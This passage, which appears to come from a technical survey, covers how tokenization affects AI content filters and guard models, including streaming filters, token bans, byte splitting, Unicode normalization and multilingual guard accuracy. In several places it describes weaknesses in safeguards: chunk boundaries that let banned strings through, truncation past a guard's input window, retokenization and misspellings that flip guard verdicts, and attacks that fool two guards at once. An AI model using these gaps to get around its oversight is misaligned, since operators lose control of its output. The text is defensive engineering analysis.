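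A model that groups bytes internally still has to divide the text somewhere. Alqahtani and colleagues argue that byte-level methods relocate tokenizer design more than they eliminate it, because the model now has to find the structure of words by itself. In BLT, a byte-level model from 2024, the boundaries depend on how predictable the next byte is, while H-Net learns them during training. A caller who can send only bytes cannot set these boundaries directly but can influence them through the surrounding text, and the same word may be grouped differently in different sentences. Further training can also move the boundaries without any change to a tokenizer file. An evaluator would therefore have to test whether such a model refuses the same request in different contexts, and repeat the test after each weight update.

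## Word and pattern filters when the text arrives in pieces

A text filter searches a string for entries on a list. An entry can be a fixed string, such as a confidential project name, or a regular expression, which is a pattern that can match many strings, such as four digits, a hyphen and four more digits. When the filter finds a match, the surrounding software can block the message, mask the matching part or alert a person.

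A word or pattern filter that runs on a complete string works the same way for every model, because the tokenizer isn't involved. It finds every occurrence of its patterns, and anyone can repeat the check and get the same result. But it only compares characters, so a search for "cat" also finds "concatenate" unless the rule requires a word boundary on both sides. No list of words covers every way to express an idea, which is why developers add learned classifiers.

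Prompts usually reach a filter as complete strings, but answers often don't, because many chat services send text to the user while the model is still generating the rest. Suppose a company wants to keep the project name "Bluebird" out of a chatbot's answers, and the tokenizer splits the name into "Blue" and "bird". A filter that checks each token's text separately will let both through, because neither is on its blocklist, and the user will see "Bluebird".

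Larger chunks make this rarer but don't prevent it. If a filter checks each chunk of $n$ characters separately, a pattern of $L$ characters crosses a boundary from $L-1$ of the $n$ possible starting positions. With 50-character chunks, the filter would miss about 14% (7 in 50) of the occurrences of "Bluebird".

### Matching on a running buffer

The repair is to search the joined text instead of the chunks:

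1. Decode each new token and add its text to a running buffer.
2. Continue the search from where the last chunk left it. For a single pattern, the matcher only has to remember how many characters of the pattern the text currently ends with. After "Blue", that number is 4.
3. If the number reaches the full length of the pattern, block or mask the match.
4. Otherwise, withhold the characters that could be the start of a match and release everything before them.
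5. When the stream ends, release whatever is left.

| New text | Characters matched | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0 | "The" | nothing |
| " Blue" | 4 | " " | "Blue" |
| " team runs" | 0 | "Blue team runs" | nothing |
| " Blue" | 4 | " " | "Blue" |
| "bird" | 8 | nothing | "Bluebird" |

For a buffer $b$ and a pattern $p$ of $L$ characters, the number of withheld characters is

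$$h(b) = \max\{k < L : \text{the last } k \text{ characters of } b \text{ equal the first } k \text{ of } p\}.$$

Since $k$ is always smaller than $L$, the filter never withholds more than $L-1$ characters. For "Bluebird" that is seven characters, or about one and a half tokens at Gemma-2's average of 4.7 bytes per token, so a reader would hardly notice the delay. When a partial match fails, the matcher must still hold any final characters that could begin a new match. After "BlueB", for example, it can release "Blue" but must hold the final "B", which may be the start of the name.

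With many patterns, $L$ is the length of the longest one. The Aho–Corasick algorithm searches for all of them in a single pass and tracks the longest ending of the text that could be the start of a pattern. *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, a Rust library, uses this algorithm to find stop sequences, the strings that end an answer. It keeps no more bytes than the longest stop sequence contains.

The limit of $L-1$ has two exceptions. If a rule requires a word boundary after "Bluebird", the filter has to withhold the complete name until the next character shows whether the word continues, as in "Bluebirds". Some regular expressions also have no longest match, such as one that matches "Project", then any number of words, then "Bluebird". For these, the developer has to set a maximum length or check the complete answer before sending it.

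vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a simple version of the running buffer for its own stop strings. It always withholds the last $L-1$ characters, whether or not they could begin a match, and releases them when the answer ends. After each update, vLLM searches the new characters together with the $L-1$ before them, which is just enough to find a match across the boundary. Its code for recognizing structural markers in a stream, such as the start of a tool call, is more selective. There, vLLM holds back text only if it could be the beginning of a marker, and then either completes the marker or releases the text as ordinary content.

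Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes a stop-string check that achieves the same goal by working with tokens. It computes in advance where each vocabulary entry's characters could fit into the stop string, then works backwards from the newest token. It therefore detects "stop" in st + op, and also in st + opera and las + topper, where the tokens extend beyond the string. The same library can stream text one whole word at a time. A filter reading that stream would receive "Bluebird" in one piece, but a two-word project name would still arrive in two.

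### Fixed windows in deployed guardrails

Some products check a stream in fixed-size chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* documents the settings of NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to chat applications. By default, NeMo Guardrails checks output in chunks of 200 tokens and includes the last 50 tokens of each chunk in the next check, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400.

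The overlap lets the filter catch short patterns that cross a boundary. The next window contains the whole match as long as no more than 50 of its tokens come before the boundary. That is enough for a project name, but not for a rule whose match can extend over several paragraphs. Because the overlap is measured in tokens, it covers less text in languages that the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces.

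Detection can still come too late. In the default setting, the user receives each chunk before the check runs, so an answer of fewer than 200 tokens arrives in full before the first check. NVIDIA offers a setting that checks each chunk before sending it. But if the first chunk ends in "Blue" and the second starts with "bird", the user receives "Blue" before the filter finds the match in the next window. This hardly matters for a project name, but the user might already have most of the digits of a long account number. A running buffer avoids this by also withholding the beginning of the match.

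For agents on Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the guardrail runs at a smaller interval, after every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. An example with an interval of three characters divides a greeting into "Hel", "lo, ", "I am", " an", " Age" and "nt". The documentation doesn't mention any overlap between pieces. If a word filter checked these pieces separately, it would find neither "Hello" nor "Agent", so a customer who relies on this setting should test it with a harmless word from the filter's list at many different positions.

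For direct calls to a model, AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back one or more chunks until the check has finished. An alternative mode sends chunks immediately and checks them in the background. This mode cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because the user has already received it by the time the check finds it.

Windows make sense for guard models because each check requires running another model, and larger windows mean fewer runs. Searching for fixed strings takes almost no compute by comparison. A service can therefore run a buffered text filter on every token and a guard model on every window.

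### Why blocking token IDs doesn't block a string

Software can also try to stop the model from writing a string by setting the probability of unwanted tokens to zero before it picks each token. Both vLLM and Hugging Face's library offer this for lists of words, but they convert the words to token IDs and apply the ban to those IDs.

In the toy vocabulary, a ban on low + est, the canonical tokenization of "lowest", stops the model from choosing est after low. But the model can still spell the word by choosing es and then t, because the ban covers only one of the word's nine tokenizations. In a real vocabulary, a ban list would also need to include sequences in which a token extends beyond the word, as in st + opera.

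In an older version of vLLM's code, a ban on a multi-token sequence blocks only the last token, and only when the token IDs immediately before it exactly match the rest of the sequence.

A list of banned words can miss a word if it ignores the space before it. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a strong penalty on a surname has no effect because the model writes the name in the middle of a sentence, where its token includes the preceding space. The penalty works once the programmer adds the space. vLLM encodes each banned word with and without a leading space, but it keeps the version with the space only if that version has the same number of tokens as the other and a different first token. If a tokenizer had a single token for " Bluebird" but used two for "Bluebird", the list would lack the form that occurs in most sentences.

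Banning the first token of a word avoids some of these gaps but blocks too much. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the example of "catatonic" in *Antislop*, a study of how to suppress overused phrases. If the tokenizer splits it into cat + atonic, a ban on the first token also blocks every other word that starts with cat. They applied such bans to Gemma-3-12B with lists of up to 8,000 patterns. With the longest list, the model's writing-quality rating fell to 28 out of 100, and the text was full of repetition, spelling errors and incoherent passages.

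### Constraints defined on characters

A constraint on characters covers every tokenization. To ban "Bluebird", the software tracks how many characters of the name the text currently ends with, as the streaming filter does. Before each step, it calculates how each possible next token would change that count, character by character, and removes the tokens that would complete the name. The results for some possible tokens after "Blue" are as follows.

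| Next token | Effect on the count of 4 | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| print | falls to 0 | yes |
| b | rises to 5 | yes |
| Blue | stays at 4, as a new start | yes |
| bird | reaches 8 | no |
| birds | reaches 8 before the "s" | no |

If the model chooses "b", the count is 5. At the next step, the software removes "ird" and every other token that would complete the name. No sequence of tokens can produce "Bluebird", however the vocabulary divides it.

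Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, give a general method for building such constraints. They write the constraint as an automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time, like the counter above. This automaton reads characters, so they combine it with a second machine, built from the vocabulary, that converts tokens into their characters. The combined automaton reads tokens directly, and they prove that every token sequence it accepts decodes to a string that satisfies the original constraint. They developed the method to force output into formats such as JSON, but an automaton can also check the rule "any text without the word Bluebird".

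The two parts stay separate until the last step. The machine built from the vocabulary is large, but a developer needs to compute it only once per model. The character constraint doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so a company can write it once and use it with all its models. Koo and colleagues' system prepares constraints about 7,000 times as fast as an earlier one. A ban is still demanding, because it leaves nearly all of the 100,000 or more tokens possible at each step. For constraints this permissive, Koo and colleagues precompute lists of the permitted tokens.

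Vieira and colleagues take another approach, using algorithms that convert a model's token probabilities into character probabilities. Software could then apply a ban directly to the next character. In tests on four public models, the algorithms approximated the character probabilities accurately with little extra computation.

When a ban acts only at the last step, the model has already written "Blue" and has to continue with something else, which may make no sense. Paech and colleagues' sampler instead searches the text after every token. When it finds a banned string, it returns to the token where the string began, lowers that token's probability from $p$ to $p \cdot 10^{-10s}$ and chooses again. The setting $s$ ranges from 0 for no ban to 1 for a complete one. In tests with Gemma-3-12B, the sampler removed all the listed patterns, and the rating for writing quality was slightly higher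 than without it. However, the frequent restarts reduced generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

For a safety rule, $s$ has to be 1. At lower values, the sampler lets a pattern through when the model has no good alternative, so that an essay about tapestries can use the word "tapestry". The service also has to withhold the start of a possible match, as a streaming filter does, because it cannot take back text that the user has already received.

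Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma to avoid the patterns without a filter. This removed the speed penalty, but the trained models produced only 83% to 92% fewer of the patterns, so training can reduce how often a filter has to act but can't replace it. All these methods ban only strings, so a model that may not write "Bluebird" can still describe the project.

### Characters spread over several tokens

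A byte-level tokenizer can split one character, such as the Devanagari letter अ, across several tokens. A program that decodes each token separately then produces replacement characters instead of the letter. A filter for a Hindi word containing that letter misses it, because the intact word never appears in the text the filter receives.

In 2023, a user of Hugging Face's server for language models reported missing and garbled characters in streamed text. Firestone and colleagues list three other serving programs, including vLLM, that had similar problems. All four relied on the false assumption that decoding tokens one by one gives the same text as decoding them together. The mistake rarely shows up in English text because each plain English letter is a single byte.

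The common fix is another buffer, where the decoder joins the bytes of all new tokens and releases text only up to the last complete character. In UTF-8, the first byte of a character determines how many bytes it has, so the decoder can distinguish an incomplete character from an invalid one. The bytes E0 A4 (in hexadecimal) are incomplete, because a third byte can turn them into अ. If the next byte is the letter "A" instead, they are invalid. The decoder never has to wait for more than three bytes. The text filter should come after the decoder.

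Methods that rely on the text of single tokens have the same weakness. Hugging Face's stop-string check, for example, uses a table of each token's text. Qwen2.5's tokenizer encodes the Korean word 끝 ("end") as one token at the start of a text but as three fragments after another word, and the check can miss the word when it is split this way.

Constraints on characters can fail as well. The symbol ∀ has the bytes E2 88 80, and a tokenizer may put the first two in one token and the third in another. A character-based constraint that permits ∀ can't process the first token, which holds only part of a character. Firestone and colleagues found this problem in two tools, Synchromesh and SynCode. In their test of SynCode, the model had to answer each of 100 social media posts with a single emoji. The character-based version crashed every time. After they rewrote its constraints to work on bytes,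 it never crashed, and the model chose the right emoji in 62% of cases.

Text filters can search bytes instead of characters. In UTF-8, the bytes of one character never occur inside another, so a search for the bytes of a valid string finds the same matches as a search for its characters. The matcher then needs no step for handling incomplete characters, but the software that displays the text still needs one.

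#### When the bytes are invalid

Waiting doesn't help if the model produces bytes that can't form a character. This can happen with any vocabulary that contains fragments of characters. Firestone and colleagues list the fully byte-level vocabularies of Llama 3, Qwen and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 among these. They also list those of Gemma and Mistral, which use single bytes only for characters that have no token of their own.

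When a decoder encounters invalid bytes, it can stop with an error, drop them or substitute a replacement character. Replacement is usually the best choice for a chat service, because one bad byte shouldn't end an answer. Dropping the bytes is the most dangerous choice. The Unicode standard strongly discourages it because it joins the text on either side, and the result may have a new meaning. Firestone and colleagues consider this warning especially relevant to programs that run code written by a language model.

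A filter should therefore check the text in the form the next program will receive. If a later component removes a replacement character after the check, the user receives a string that the filter never checked. At the end of the stream, the decoder should turn any incomplete character into a replacement character before the final check.

### Normalizing text before matching

A filter for "café" can also fail on complete, valid text if the list and the text encode "é" differently. Converting both to NFC solves this. NFC treats only sequences that Unicode defines as equivalent as the same, but it still replaces some variant characters that occur in Japanese names.

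Many variations remain after NFC, so developers often add stronger steps. They may use NFKC, ignore case, remove accents and other marks, or replace letters with similar-looking ones from another alphabet. Each step lets the filter match more variants of a listed word but also makes more unrelated words identical.

| Step | Original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | 10² | 102 |
| Ignoring case | German "Maße" (dimensions) | "masse", the same as for "Masse" (mass) |
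| Removing marks | Spanish "año" (year) | "ano" (anus) |
| Removing marks | Hindi "फूल" (flower) | "फल" (fruit) |
| Replacing look-alikes | Russian "сор" (litter) | "cop" |

A profanity filter that removes accents would flag Spanish sentences about years, because "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus). Removing marks does more damage in scripts such as Devanagari, where many of the marks are vowels. Deleting invisible characters also causes errors, because Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner inside ordinary words and many emoji need the zero-width joiner to hold their parts together. Developers should measure false matches separately for each language, since tests on English text would show almost none of these errors.

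Normalization also complicates streaming. If one chunk ends in "e" and the next begins with a separate accent, normalizing each chunk on its own leaves two characters where the joined text would have one. The filter has to withhold the last letter until it has checked that no mark follows. It also has to record which original characters each normalized character came from. For example, NFKC turns the single character "ﬁ" into two letters, so a match at position 20 of the normalized text may be at position 19 of the original. Masking the original at position 20 would then cover the wrong letters.

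For input, the developer has to decide whether the model receives the original text or the normalized version. If the filter checks a normalized copy but the model receives the original, the filter may block a message for a word that appears only in the copy, or pass a message that the model's tokenizer encodes quite differently from the copy. Firestone and colleagues warn that, even when a service accepts only text, strings that look alike to a reader could weaken a model's safety training much as non-canonical tokenizations do.

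Sending the normalized text to the model removes the mismatch, but the model then answers an altered question. NFKC turns 10² + 1 into 102 + 1, so a student who asks for its value would get the wrong answer. A reasonable compromise is to apply NFC to the message, so the filter and the model start from the same string, and to use the stronger steps only on a copy for matching. Those steps produce more false matches, so a match found only in the copy is better treated as a reason to check the message more closely than as grounds for blocking it.

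## Safety classifiers that have their own tokenizer

A guard model is a neural network, so unlike a text filter it needs tokens as input. The surrounding software usually passes it a plain string, which the guard's own tokenizer encodes. A typical example is the small guard in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which looks for attempts to override a model's instructions and labels each string "benign" or "malicious". It protects Llama models, but Meta built it on DeBERTa, a Microsoft model with a different vocabulary.

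Encoding the text again helps because the guard always receives its own canonical tokenization, however a caller split the text for the main model. It would therefore give the same score to an ordinary prompt and to the retokenized versions that Wolf and colleagues used to weaken refusal.

The disadvantage is that the guard and the main model can receive the same string split into different tokens. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the tokenizers of two guards, a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Meta's Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard's tokenizer produced 1.729 times as many tokens on average (± 0.161), so 20 DeBERTa tokens became about 35. The test used 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens rather than ordinary text, which probably inflated the ratio because Llama Guard's tokenizer often had to split those tokens. Leong suggests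 that the mismatch could explain why inputs that fool one guard often fail against the other, but did not test this.

If the guard and the main model use different tokenizers, the guard's tokenizer may split a word that is a single token for the main model into unfamiliar fragments. A long text may also not fit into the guard's input window, and the guard's scores may be less reliable in languages that its tokenizer splits into many small pieces.

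### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

Suppose a guard's vocabulary contains "parcel" as one token. If a user types "parcle", the tokenizer may produce par + c + le, a sequence that was rare in the guard's training data. A person still recognizes the word, and a large main model probably does too. The guard may not, because models learn imperfectly to rebuild words from pieces, and many guards are far smaller than the models they protect. The smallest version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, has 22 million parameters.

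Researchers have changed guards' verdicts by changing how the guards' tokenizers split words, as *SelfGrader* (2026), a study of a more resistant detector, reports.

Ordinary noise in text can have a similar effect, which developers can measure without an attack. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish-language benchmark for guards, has a test set of 900 examples, a copy with typos, scanning errors and altered accents, and an English translation. Developers can run a guard on all three to see how much accuracy it loses to noise and how much to the change of language.

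### When the text doesn't fit

A guard's input window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. If the window holds $W$ tokens and a text averages $c$ characters per token, the guard can read about $W \times c$ characters.

For Llama Prompt Guard 2, $W$ is 512. A 2,000-character text takes 444 tokens at 4.5 characters per token, so the guard reads all of it. At 2.5 characters per token, a text of the same length takes 800 tokens, and the guard reads only the first 1,280 characters, missing more than a third of the text. The few special tokens that the guard adds slightly reduce how much text it can read. Limiting messages to 2,000 characters therefore doesn't guarantee that the guard reads every message in full.

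Depending on the software, the rest may trigger an error message, which at least alerts someone, or be silently cut off, which produces a normal-looking score. Leong describes a case from the same study in which the test software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. One set contained 300 texts, all longer than 2,000 characters, with a harmful passage inside harmless material. For 200 of them, the guards received only the harmless part. The monitor under test still raised alarms because the harmless material also differed from the usual traffic, so the results looked like a success.

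Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The segments should overlap, as the windows in NeMo Guardrails do. With an overlap of $V$ tokens, a text of $N$ tokens (where $N$ is larger than $W$) needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{N - V}{W - V} \right\rceil$$

segments. With an overlap of 64 tokens, a document of 20,000 characters needs 10 segments at 4.5 characters per token and 18 at 2.5. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger version, gives a time of 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token input on an A100, a data-centre chip. The two documents would therefore take about 0.9 and 1.7 seconds of computing time, although parallel scanning shortens the wait.

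Splitting also raises the number of false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and the errors are independent, it will flag 9.6% of harmless documents with 10 segments and 16.5% of those with 18. Users who write in a fragmented language would then have more of their harmless documents blocked. Developers can avoid this by setting the alarm threshold on whole documents, separately for each language.

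*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard for model responses that needs less computation. Its developers trained the guard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, the guard scores one window at the start and one at the end, and uses the higher score where they overlap. This roughly doubles the length it can cover but leaves the middle of very long responses unchecked. In a 6,000-token response, the guard would skip at least 1,900 tokens.

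Token limits can also cut off a guard's answer. Some services use a general-purpose language model as a guard and ask it for a risk score. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, which counts towards the limit. Leong found that, with a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. The test software replaced the empty answers with a default score of 1.0, the highest risk, so some models at first seemed to flag every prompt. A default of 0 would have let those prompts through.

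Harmless test prompts may not reveal how large the token limit has to be. Half of o3's answers to simple benign prompts were valid at a limit of about 46 tokens, but reaching the same share for harmful prompts with added attack text took 117. Leong advises treating an empty answer as a failure of the guard, never as a verdict.

### Uneven scores across languages

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the report on a guard of that name, compares many guards on the same set of prompts in different languages. The table shows some of their F1 scores, out of 100. F1 combines the share of a guard's alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts it catches.

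| Guard | English | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 88.9 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, strict setting | 89.3 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 88.8 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 84.7 |
| WildGuard-7B | 88.8 | 81.0 | 72.2 | 52.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 76.8 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 74.4 | 62.5 | 59.9 | 58.2 |

Every guard in the table does best in English, but the size of the gap varies widely. WildGuard and the much smaller YuFeng-XGuard have the same English score, so an English test would not show that WildGuard is 32 points worse in Arabic. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also found that every family of guards it tested scored highest in English, some above 97, and that these scores did not carry over to low-resource languages, meaning those with little training text.

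Tokenization probably contributes to the gaps, but these comparisons can't show how much. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten general language models on exam-style questions in five subjects. Accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons, although the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. Languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training data, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. The controlled experiments by Meister and colleagues and by Ghosh and Jyothi are better evidence that token boundaries themselves matter, but they also tested language models, not guards.

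The pattern in the table suggests that training data matters a great deal. PolyGuard has one of the smallest gaps, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a prompt guard, notes that PolyGuard's training data includes machine translations. However, the test prompts also come from the PolyGuard project, which may favour it. The two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2 fit this explanation too. Meta measured how reliably each ranks attacks above benign prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The larger version, which has a multilingual base model, scored 0.998 in English and 0.995 across languages. The smaller one, whose base model has no multilingual training, scored 0.995 and 0.942.

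Models aren't always less safe in languages whose text the tokenizer fragments. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied refusals by main models rather than guards. They tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones. A check of the Grok answers found that the models had rarely misunderstood the question, so incomprehension doesn't explain the result.

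A developer therefore has to test a guard in every language it will serve, using matched prompts, and report missed harm and false alarms separately. Better training data is the obvious first step to narrowing a gap between languages. The training data for HaloGuard 1.0 includes both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages. If a language appeared mostly in harmful examples, the guard could learn to treat the language itself, or the short tokens its text is split into, as a sign of danger.

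### Counting characters per token

Fragmentation can also serve as a warning sign. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a filter for encoded text, such as reversed words or a letter-shift cipher, which a main model may understand even if the guard does not. Because such strings are rare in a tokenizer's training text, the tokenizer has to build them from short pieces. The filter computes

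$$\text{CPT}(x) = \frac{\text{number of characters in } x}{\text{number of tokens in } x}$$

and flags the text if the result is below a threshold. In one example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token. After a letter shift, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

The test data consisted of 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and five encoded versions of each, about 120,000 texts in total. The best threshold was 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokenizer, 2.71 for Llama 3.2's, 2.81 for Gemma 3's and 2.92 for GPT-4o's. At these thresholds, the filter sorted 99.7% to 99.9% of the texts correctly. The main model's tokenizer has to count the tokens anyway, so the check takes almost no extra computation, whereas a guard has to run a neural network.

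The accuracy is less impressive for a service whose traffic is nearly all ordinary text. For each tokenizer, the accuracy was identical for four of the five encodings, which suggests that the errors for those four were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. If so, the false-alarm rate was between 0.4% (Llama 3.2) and 1.2% (Gemma 3). At those rates, a service that receives a million harmless English prompts a day would flag 4,000 to 12,000 of them. Zychlinski and Kainan also chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure accuracy, so new data could give worse results.

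They did not measure false positives on code, which contains many symbols and unusual names. Tables of numbers are also likely to cause false positives. Llama 3.2's tokenizer puts at most three digits in a token, so it splits "123,456,789" into five tokens. That is 2.2 characters per token, well below the threshold of 2.71.

The filter also confuses ordinary Chinese and Arabic with encoded English. To fix this, Zychlinski and Kainan use GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits most characters in these scripts into fragments. They decode each token separately, add up the lengths of the decoded strings and divide by the length of the text. For plain English, this ratio is exactly 1. The three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") become six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character, so the ratio is at least 2. A ratio above 1 indicates that the text isn't in the Latin alphabet and that the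 usual threshold doesn't apply.

This removes a source of false alarms but does not extend the protection, because Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic. It also does not help with languages such as Swahili, which uses plain Latin letters but may still have few characters per token, so these languages need their own thresholds.

An encoded passage inside a longer message may not lower the average enough to trigger the filter, so Zychlinski and Kainan also apply the filter to a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. But with a window that short, the filter could easily flag a product code, a web address or a foreign name, and a long message contains hundreds of windows. Zychlinski and Kainan give no false-alarm rate for this version.

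Given these error rates, a low value is a better reason to send a message to a slower check than to block it. For that purpose, it makes sense to count tokens with the guard's tokenizer too, because that count shows when the guard is receiving fragments.

### Comparing the scores of two guards

A second guard can reveal that an input has misled the first. Let $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ be the probabilities that two guards assign to a text being unsafe. Leong's system raises an alarm when the difference

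$$D(x) = |f_B(x) - f_A(x)|$$

is larger than it is for 95% of clean inputs.

Leong used an automated attack to alter 100 harmful prompts so that the fine-tuned DeBERTa would score them as safe, and 49 fell below its threshold. Comparing DeBERTa with Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of the 49 (75.5%), and comparing it with Text-Moderation, another DeBERTa-based guard, flagged 46 (93.9%). Together the two comparisons flagged 48, and adding a third guard caught no more. When random text of the same length replaced the attack, the comparison with Llama Guard flagged only 12.2%, so it doesn't flag every unusual input.

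The threshold is set so that about 5% of clean inputs trigger the alarm, and using two extra guards raises this to between 5% and 10%. That rate may be acceptable for choosing messages to review, but not for blocking them automatically.

Leong got fewer false alarms with a general-purpose language model as the second guard. This test used a different rule, which raised an alarm only if the second model scored the text as unsafe and DeBERTa scored it as safe. GPT-4o-mini flagged 83.7% of the 49 prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 benign ones. Detection rates ranged from 49% to 96% across 19 such models.

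In a trial with GPT-4o-mini as the first guard and GPT-4.1 as the second, adding the second model raised the cost per 1,000 queries from \$0.017 to \$0.240. The median response time rose from 0.67 to 1.83 seconds when the two ran one after the other, and Leong estimates it would be about 1.2 seconds if they ran at the same time. None of the 150 benign queries caused an alarm.

In the same trial, however, only one of 50 harmful queries did. Both models had generally given the harmful queries high risk scores, so there was no disagreement to detect. That is harmless when the first guard blocks the message anyway, but the alarm also fails to go off when both guards miss a harmful message. In a separate test, two closely related guards scored 13 prompts as unsafe, and an attack on both guards at once changed both scores to "safe" for 6 of them. Agreement between guards is therefore weak evidence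 that a message is safe.

### Making the guard less sensitive to splits

Another approach is to train the guard on many tokenizations of the same text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a Llama model with about one billion parameters, using puzzles about the letters in words. After fine-tuning on canonical tokenizations alone, the model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the questions were tokenized randomly. Fine-tuning on varied tokenizations reduced the drop to less than a point without lowering accuracy on canonical input. The method requires extra computation only during training.

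How random splits are chosen matters in the worst case. StochasTok repeatedly cuts a token into two vocabulary entries, so it can't turn "revolution" into re + vol + ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues' Uniform-K method instead samples evenly from all the splits at a given distance from the canonical one. On splits selected to cause errors, the model trained on canonical splits got 6.1% of the questions right, while a model trained with Uniform-K got 69.6%.

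These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, not guards. A guard that encodes its own input also never receives a random split of unchanged text. It does receive typos and odd spacing, which change the characters as well as the tokens. The benefits of Wolf and colleagues' consistency training of main models carried over to misspelled prompts, so training guards on varied tokenizations may help them too, but developers would need to test this.

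Some guard developers alter the training text directly. *AprielGuard* (2025), the report on another guard, describes adding typos, character noise, number-for-letter substitutions and rewordings to the training data. An advantage over random tokenization is that these examples resemble what the guard will receive in use.

According to its model card, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 uses a modified tokenizer to resist fragmented tokens and inserted spaces. The larger version takes as long per input as its predecessor, so the change does not appear to slow it down. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign English prompts, it caught 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. But Meta attributes this improvement to a new training objective and gives no separate figure for the tokenizer. Customers can add extra spaces to harmless sentences and check whether the scores change.

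The guard may then ignore a difference that the main model's tokenizer keeps, as can happen when a filter runs on a normalized copy of the text. This is often the right choice for a guard, because it should give the same verdict on texts that a reader would consider the same.

### Should a guard share the main model's tokenizer?

A guard that shares the main model's tokenizer can receive the same token IDs as the main model, so its input is the exact sequence, including any non-canonical splits. Context windows of the same size also hold the same amount of text in both models. Sharing allows the guard to follow a response token by token, and some streaming guards, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, depend on a shared tokenizer for this.

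If the guard shares the main model's tokenizer, both models fragment the same words and languages. A guard fine-tuned from the main model also inherits its under-trained token vectors. If the guard reads token IDs instead of text, a non-canonical split that weakens the main model's refusal might mislead the guard as well. A shared tokenizer ties the guard to one model family, so a new main model with a new vocabulary would require a new guard.

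A separate tokenizer lets a developer change the guard without touching the main model, as Meta did, or keep the guard when the main model changes. The guard may also work well on text that the main model's tokenizer fragments. But the developer has to manage a guard whose context window differs from the main model's, as do the languages it handles poorly.

Leong's results give only mixed support for the idea that guards with different tokenizers make independent errors. Llama Guard has a different tokenizer from DeBERTa, and none of 50 inputs that had evaded DeBERTa changed a Llama Guard verdict from unsafe to safe. But the best second guard for detecting attacks on DeBERTa was Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture and the same kind of tokenizer but a different training history. The study included only four guards, too few to isolate the tokenizer's effect, but a different tokenizer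 was clearly not necessary for a useful second check.

For a guard that classifies complete texts, accuracy in the languages of the service is a better basis for choosing than the tokenizer. Alqahtani and colleagues point out that measures such as tokens per word correlate only weakly with performance, so token counts can't replace accuracy tests. They do show which languages to test most thoroughly and how long a message can be before it exceeds the guard's input limit. Sharing a tokenizer with the main model becomes more important when the guard has to classify a response while the main model is still generating it.

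## Checking output while it is being generated

A service can hold back a language model's answer until a guard model has approved all of it. If the language model writes 50 tokens a second, the user then waits 20 seconds before seeing any of a 1,000-token answer. The service can instead show each token immediately and check the answer at the end, but by then the user has already read any text that the check flags.

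A streaming guard checks the answer while the main model is still generating it, which is harder than checking a finished text. Suppose a school doesn't want its chatbot to give away quiz answers, and a pupil asks for the capital of France. A reply that starts with "The capital of France is" could continue with "Paris" or with "a city you read about in chapter 3". If the guard stops the reply here, it may block a permitted answer, but if it waits for one more word, the pupil may already have seen "Paris".

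An ordinary guard model is poorly suited to checking output during generation. Each check has to cover everything written so far. If a service checks a 320-token answer after every 32 tokens and can't reuse earlier computation, the guard processes 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, 5.5 times the length of the answer. The guard can also be less accurate on unfinished answers. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter classifier on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 7% of benign answers when it received them complete, but 37% when it judged them as they grew.

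### How Qwen3Guard-Stream works

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, available in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It consists of a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers, or heads, on top of the last layer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the process:

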